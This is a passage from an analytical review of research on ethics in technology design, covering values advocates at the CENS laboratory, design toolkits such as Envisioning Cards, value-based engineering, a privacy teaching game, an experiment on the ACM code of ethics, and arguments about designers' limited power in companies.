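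The main drawback of using an advocate is the time it takes. An advocate may need months to understand a system well enough to see where values enter into it. At NDN and PHeNoM, where the advocates worked mostly at a distance, Shilton and Anderson report that building trust took years. It can go faster in person. In *Technology Development with an Agenda* (2010), Shilton reports having some influence at CENS after a month or two, and argues that being in the laboratory every day matters more than staying for years. But she also had the support of the laboratory's leaders, which an advocate can't count on elsewhere.

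Shilton and Anderson acknowledge that advocates tend to arrive with a list of values, often Western ones, and may become the team's only authority on ethics. In the CENS interviews, a postdoctoral researcher called it a relief to have an expert on the team, because "we don't have to think about it". An advocate can therefore increase ethical discussion while engineers feel less responsible for it. Advocates can also compromise on their own principles. Shilton once surprised herself by suggesting that a health project track people's location continuously, against her principle of collecting as little data as possible. She saw some benefit in showing engineers that she could compromise, but recommended that advocates report to somebody outside the laboratory.

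### Leaders as moral exemplars

Ethical expertise can also come from within the team. Chuck Huff and colleagues studied moral exemplars, computing professionals whose peers nominated them for long-term ethical leadership. Some were reformers who tried to change established systems, and others were craftspeople who built things to help people.

Several CENS leaders could steer projects through persuasion, authority and control of funding, and they required anyone borrowing equipment for a study to fill in an ethics form first. Most students denied that their supervisors' values affected them. In one meeting, a student said that any pressure over which projects to choose came from the university or the research funder. The director, who was his supervisor, pointed out incredulously that there was somebody in between. Only two interviewees openly acknowledged such influence. Shilton had watched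 supervisors change the direction of projects and did not find the denials completely honest, though students may also have shared their supervisors' concerns from the start.

Shilton and Anderson think that moral exemplars may be the most efficient and sustainable model, since the person making the technical decision also sees the ethical one. They add that people can learn to behave like exemplars, but that ethics training is often a cursory online module. Until that changes, a team's attention to ethics depends on who leads it, and one of the CENS leaders told Shilton that privacy was "an illusion".

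### Questioning decisions as researchers make them

Shilton groups together two related approaches from outside HCI. Technology assessment traditionally means studying a technology's likely effects and reporting on them, often to a government. Real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002, takes place during the research. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, counts it among the approaches that aim to steer a technology's development and to involve people beyond governmental or societal actors.

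In socio-technical integration research, an outsider such as a social scientist spends time with the researchers in a single laboratory and questions their decisions as they make them. The group doesn't have to agree on a list of values first. For example, if a scientist is choosing between two materials, the outsider might ask what else they considered and who the choice could affect.

Erik Fisher tried such questioning in a laboratory study, *Ethnographic Invention* (2007). He wanted to bring out the scientists' "latent concerns", which they already had but didn't normally voice. Shilton and Anderson report that Fisher meant the work to be more descriptive than prescriptive, but concluded that making decisions more transparent to the people who made them was "necessarily a form of intervention". This makes the method useful to someone who wants to influence a laboratory, but it also makes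 it hard to learn how the scientists would have decided had nobody asked. A CENS leader said that not asking had an effect too, because if Shilton didn't ask whether the team should do something, she was implicitly giving permission.

### What the cyclists were not shown

Developers at CENS built Biketastic, a program for planning and recording bicycle routes, and showed prototypes to focus groups of Los Angeles cyclists. Very few of the cyclists expressed concerns about privacy, although the program would record their homes, their workplaces and the way they rode to work. Some developers concluded that users didn't care about privacy.

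However, the prototypes showed only the interface, not how CENS would store the data or how easily someone could share, steal or sell it. Shilton and Anderson suggest that the cyclists might have had other concerns if they had participated fully in the design. The focus groups were an example of user-centred design, in which people react to what designers show them, and the designers had not shown the cyclists the risks in handling the data.

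Another CENS project went differently. The team developing software for HIV-positive people to record risky behaviour discussed the idea with groups at AIDS Project Los Angeles. The participants repeatedly raised privacy. Some feared that the police would search their phones for answers about drug use. Several became more willing once the organiser explained that the answers would go to a research study, or that a password would protect them. A CENS researcher who attended the discussions wrote to colleagues that the experience had really stayed with her.

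This shows that users will discuss privacy in detail when they can see what is at stake. It doesn't prove that the cyclists said little about privacy because of the prototypes, since sex and drug use are far more sensitive than bicycle routes, and the organiser had asked about them directly. The cyclists may not have minded the storage and sharing. The developers knew only that few cyclists objected to the screens they saw. They could have found out more by explaining the storage and sharing to one group of cyclists and not to another.

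### From talk to products

The fieldwork shows in detail how ethical discussion starts, but gives much less evidence on whether it leads to better products. The Personal Data Vault is the best evidence that it can. Engineers built a prototype and published several papers on it, and the student who led the work came to find privacy technically interesting. But when the team behind a CENS health application ran short of time, it left the vault out of the first version and connected the phones directly to the database. Shilton did not compare CENS with a similar laboratory that had no advocate, or follow users to see whether the vault protected them.

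Her double role also makes the results harder to interpret. She had named privacy, consent, equity and forgetting as the values that CENS should care about, and then looked for them in her notes. The students knew what interested her when she interviewed them. Shilton acknowledges that it became very difficult to separate the values she had found from those she had introduced. She asked a fellow student to code three of the interviews independently and refined her categories after discussing where they differed, but that could not remove her influence on what people said. The case for self-testing is stronger than most, because people could feel embarrassed by a map of their own driving without an advocate's help. Even so, all three projects were academic, and CENS had leaders who already cared about privacy and a director who no longer had to worry about tenure.

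Shilton and Daniel Greene later studied developers without joining them, by analysing discussions of privacy in online forums for iPhone and Android developers (*Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, 2019). Particular work practices again prompted the discussions, though the practices differed between the two platforms. Developers on both gave similar justifications for privacy, including cautionary tales, moral judgements and technical reasons. The study extends the idea of levers beyond the university, and no advocate was present to influence the developers. But forum posts show what developers say rather than what they do, and developers who never think about privacy are unlikely to post about it.

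In *Adapting Ethical Sensitivity as a Construct to Study Technology Design Teams*, Karen Boyd and Shilton (2021) borrow a concept from research on other professions to describe what happens after somebody notices a problem. The concept, ethical sensitivity, involves recognising an ethical problem, understanding its particulars and judging what to do. In the webcam case, the staff member recognised that broadcasting the office was a problem and understood that it affected the interns in particular, and the staff decided to turn the cameras away. Separating these steps lets a researcher see where a team stops. The developers of the health application knew about the privacy problem and had thought of a solution, but they released the first version without it.

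## What studies of tools and practitioners show

Shilton's fieldwork shows what can happen when a team has a researcher to raise ethical questions, but most teams don't have one. Chapter 4 of the monograph ends with two proposals, ethical system development and toolkits for designers, that a team could adopt without such help. Either one matters only if teams use it and it changes the product.

### A deck of cards

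*Envisioning Cards* (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) is a VSD toolkit, now in its second edition. The 2011 original had 32 cards in four suits: Stakeholders, Time, Values and Pervasiveness. A Multi-lifespan suit, about effects that outlast a human life, followed in 2018. The new edition has 42 cards and is free to download. Its examples of stakeholders now include humpback whales and oceans.

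A guide for practitioners, also called *Envisioning Cards*, suggests two ways to use the cards. A team can draw a card at random, do the activity on it, and draw another after making some progress on the issue. Or it can choose the cards relevant to its project and display them where everyone will see them. If the designers of the shared calendar drew a card about indirect stakeholders, they might think of a client whose name appears in a meeting title. A card about time might lead them to ask how a five-year record of someone's afternoons could be used in a dispute over dismissal.

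The cards are cheap and teams can use them without an ethicist, but they leave all the judgement to the team, which can discuss values well without changing anything as a result. TH Köln's *Design Methodology*, an account of a class exercise, is typical of the informal evidence. Student groups took at least one card from each of the four original suits. The teacher reported lively debates, especially when the groups then drew value sketches, a separate VSD method. Afterwards the students said the cards had made them more confident.

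Designers have plenty of tools to choose from. *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (2023) maps 63 methods.

### From stakeholders to requirements

A card can start a conversation, but an engineer still needs to know what to build. Ethical system development is supposed to provide this. By that heading, Shilton most likely means the process in Sarah Spiekermann's *Ethical IT Innovation: A Value-Based System Design Approach* (2015), which is in the monograph's reference list and which Shilton also endorsed. Spiekermann follows the usual stages of an IT project and adds ethical work to each. With the shared calendar, it might go like this:

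1. **Planning.** The team lists the people affected, works out which values are at stake and defines them for this case. Privacy might mean that colleagues can't tell why somebody is away. The team also checks whether the project is feasible.
2. **Analysis.** The team studies the setting and looks for value dams and flows. A dam is a feature that some stakeholders oppose strongly enough to reject the system, such as showing the titles of appointments. A flow is a feature that many would welcome, such as quick scheduling. The team then sets priorities and turns them into development goals, for example that colleagues can arrange a meeting without seeing each other's whole day.
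3. **Design.** The team asks what could defeat each goal and chooses controls. A manager might request one slot after another until the whole day is visible, so the team could limit the number of requests. It compares alternative designs and builds one.

By the end, a general wish for privacy has become a requirement that a tester can check, such as "the calendar offers at most three free slots per request".

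*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) describes a later version of the approach. It draws on VSD, participatory design and material value ethics, a philosophical theory that treats values as real and not just as matters of preference. The theory gives a team some basis for overruling what stakeholders say they want, but only if the team accepts it. The paper also discusses how hard it is to take responsibility in a network of services that nobody fully controls. For example, the calendar's designers might protect its data carefully but then pass the data to a video-call provider whose practices they can't inspect.

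Spiekermann's work also led to IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, according to an endorsement of her *Value-based Engineering*. A team can cite a standard when a manager asks why it is spending time on ethics. But Spiekermann and Winkler explain how the process should work and do not compare systems built with and without it. Deadlines can also take priority over a written requirement, as they did at CENS over the Personal Data Vault, even though it was a working prototype.

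### What students gained from a game

Shilton, Heidenblad and colleagues (2020), in *Role-Playing Computer Ethics*, built values levers into a teaching game, the Privacy by Design simulation. The players are a team moving a health app from the permissive "Robot" platform (Android) to the stricter "Fruit" platform (iOS). They have to write a privacy policy and decide what technical changes it requires. Their roles give them conflicting priorities. The manager wants to finish the project, while the user experience designer argues for the users. In the online version, players also receive messages from fictional colleagues as they work, such as a marketing director who proposes sharing data with an insurance company and a head of the legal department who worries about data breaches.

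The online version needed a paid platform and a moderator, so the researchers also made a board game that a class can play in 75 minutes. Players decide together what data to collect and whom to share it with. Each decision adds or takes away developer time and user trust, and they lose if either runs out.

The researchers planned to test students before and after the online simulation, but the students scored so highly beforehand that the researchers could not measure any improvement. In the test, students read three stories about app developers and picked out the ethical issues from a list that also included ordinary work matters. Shilton and colleagues concluded that the students were already skilled at identifying ethical issues. That may be too generous, since the list helped students see where to look. The CENS students had no list, and they built tracking software without thinking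 much about the data. The test also measured only whether students could recognize ethical issues, while the simulation gives practice in understanding the details of a problem and deciding what to do.

The researchers then surveyed 224 students who had played the board game. About 65% found it interesting, and about as many said it had helped them think more about ethical issues. Fewer found it relevant (56%) or said it had increased their interest in the ethics of app design (54%). Students in a mobile programming course rated the game's relevance 3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.31 in an introductory information science course, so students probably find the game more relevant when the ethical problem concerns something they are learning to build. Only eight professionals answered the survey. Seven found the game interesting and five found it relevant.

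These are opinions about a class, collected without a comparison group. Ninety per cent of the students wanted to learn more about ethics in their technical classes, but they might have said so before playing. *Learning Information Ethical Decision Making With a Simulation Game* reports that players of another simulation rated it 5.33 out of 6 for raising their awareness of ethical issues and 5.01 for improving their decision-making skills, though players can feel more skilled without making better decisions.

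### Testing a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) came closer to measuring decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then said what they would do in eleven situations, seven of which came from developers' posts on a question-and-answer site. In one situation, they could either download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office.

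The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the project description.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. With about fifty professionals in each group, a study will usually detect only differences of at least 25 to 30 percentage points. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not. That could be a real effect, but the students showed no similar gap (45% against 47%), and with eleven comparisons a few large gaps will turn up by chance. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment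 tested the effect of adding the code to a general reminder. That may be smaller than the effect of the code alone. In other professions, several similar studies found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, though others found no effect.

Nineteen students in McNamara and colleagues' study mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less during inspections. None of them said they would write software to cheat such a test, and students who didn't mention the scandal were more likely to say they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting decisions to well-known cases might work where a code of ethics does not. But they didn't choose at random which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

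Even a clear effect would have shown only what people say they would do. Someone filling in a questionnaire can refuse a request without explaining the refusal to a manager. Widder and colleagues tried a game about the harms of AI with teams inside companies. They found that playing it was unlikely to change products directly but might help people find colleagues who shared their concerns, according to Wong's *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025).

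### What researchers found in workplaces

Studies of designers at work help explain why tools have so little influence. Öz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on ethics in design practice from the ten years before autumn 2024, 38 of them published in 2020 or later. About half of the studies used interviews. The studies commonly found that designers often leave ethics tools unused because they find them too abstract or too far from their daily work. Many designers also struggled to say what ethics meant and talked about privacy or sustainability instead.

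Öz and colleagues describe a move away from fixed principles, with researchers in their sample treating ethics as part of design work itself. These researchers see ethics as dependent on context, changing over time and open to cultivation. This fits the monograph's emphasis on everyday practice. However, Öz and colleagues included only papers whose central focus was ethics in design practice, so they can't say how much of the wider field has moved the same way. They excluded theoretical papers, studies of teaching and of online forums, papers on single themes such as privacy or accessibility, and work on AI ethics unless designers took part. These criteria would have excluded both Shilton's teaching game and her study with Greene of developer forums.

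The growth in papers shows a shift in what researchers study, but not whether products improved. Most of the papers (29) aimed at least partly to understand how designers deal with ethics. Only 8%, or about four, followed the same people over a long period. This is a serious gap for researchers who think ethics changes over time, and it means few researchers stayed long enough to see whether a workshop affected a product.

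Varanasi and Goyal (2023) cover part of what Öz and colleagues left out. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, they interviewed 23 practitioners from ten organisations who were trying to build AI products responsibly. They found that both top-down and bottom-up institutional structures placed burdens on people in various roles that kept them from upholding the values they were supposed to promote.

Varanasi and Goyal also identified ten values levers, but unlike Shilton, they use the term for creative activities that practitioners use to get people talking about values and to reduce conflict, rather than for routine work such as testing. Their interviews therefore show that people in companies found ways to hold such conversations, but are weaker support for the claim that routine work starts them. The interviews date from April to June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a recruitment agency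 had looked for people already involved in responsible AI, so they are best read as a record of how committed staff coped at that time.

### When designers can't change the product

Wong argues that HCI researchers mostly make ethics tools for an imagined designer who has the power to change a product after using the tools. Many real designers lack that power. They may depend on their employer for a visa, fear for their reputation, or lose their allies in the next reorganisation. Managers have the power but often have financial reasons to leave the product alone.

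Wong's main example is Francine, who worked on user experience at a large business software company. She and her co-workers learned that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross borders. The client wanted help improving its installation of the software. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter explaining how this violated their values, and she felt her immediate manager supported them. But a chief officer replied, in effect, "do your job", and warned that otherwise anyone might stop work over their personal values. The company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine was glad not to do the work herself but frustrated that the client still got help.

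Francine had recognised a problem, found an ally and spoken up, and it is hard to see what a toolkit could have added. But her case is a slightly unfair test of design tools because she objected to a customer rather than a feature. A designer who wants a more private default may meet less resistance than one who wants to turn away business. Wong's broader argument also rests on a series of workplace studies. In one, Ali and colleagues (2023) found that individuals often lacked the power to change a design and that frequent reorganisations made this worse.

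Wong proposes designing the conditions in which people raise ethical concerns, which he calls infrastructure. Within a company, this could mean changing who takes part in existing product reviews, who can see the reasoning and how people can contest a decision. Companies could also credit ethics work in performance evaluations, although Wong warns that making this work visible can expose employees who criticise their employer. Researchers could design tools for finding allies. Outside the company, regulators could require firms to tell investors about the privacy and AI risks of their products.

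Standards and laws can also give advocates a chance to raise their concerns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework lists user experience experts among the people to involve, so designers at companies that follow it have a reason to take part in discussions. Deng and colleagues observed staff using privacy impact assessments, which data protection laws often require, to raise fairness concerns as well.

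The proposals are plausible, but Wong gives examples of them without testing them. Formal processes can also turn into paperwork, as university ethics review did for the students at CENS. A new review would have helped Francine only if it covered the choice of clients and a reviewer could overrule the chief officer. Wong still wants tools, but ones designed for people with limited power. For instance, a tool could help a designer present privacy as a regulatory risk to managers who care more about that risk than about users.

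### How far the monograph anticipated this

Shilton had already acknowledged the limits of design, but with a different emphasis from Wong's. They are the last topic of Chapter 5, after cultures of ethics and data-oriented design, and take up about a page, while most of Chapter 4 concerns what designers and their collaborators can do within a project. Part of Chapter 5 also seems to concern researchers' own conduct, since the reference list includes several works on the ethics of studying people through online data.

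Wong borrows Shilton's definition of ethics and idea of the values advocate, and counts values levers among the social factors that affect ethical work. The monograph cites Shilton's research with Greene, which comes close to Wong's argument about rules. As Shilton and colleagues summarise it, Apple's requirements led iPhone developers to discuss privacy often, but the requirements also imposed a narrow definition of privacy based on notice and consent. Google intervened less, and Android developers discussed privacy less often but came up with a wider and more creative range of solutions.

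Shilton thus anticipated both the problem and part of Wong's remedy, since Apple's rules reached far more developers than any advocate could. Wong also proposes that HCI researchers help write such rules. The comparison with Android suggests that researchers should be careful about how much they define in advance, because developers may stop looking for better forms of privacy once they have satisfied the official definition.
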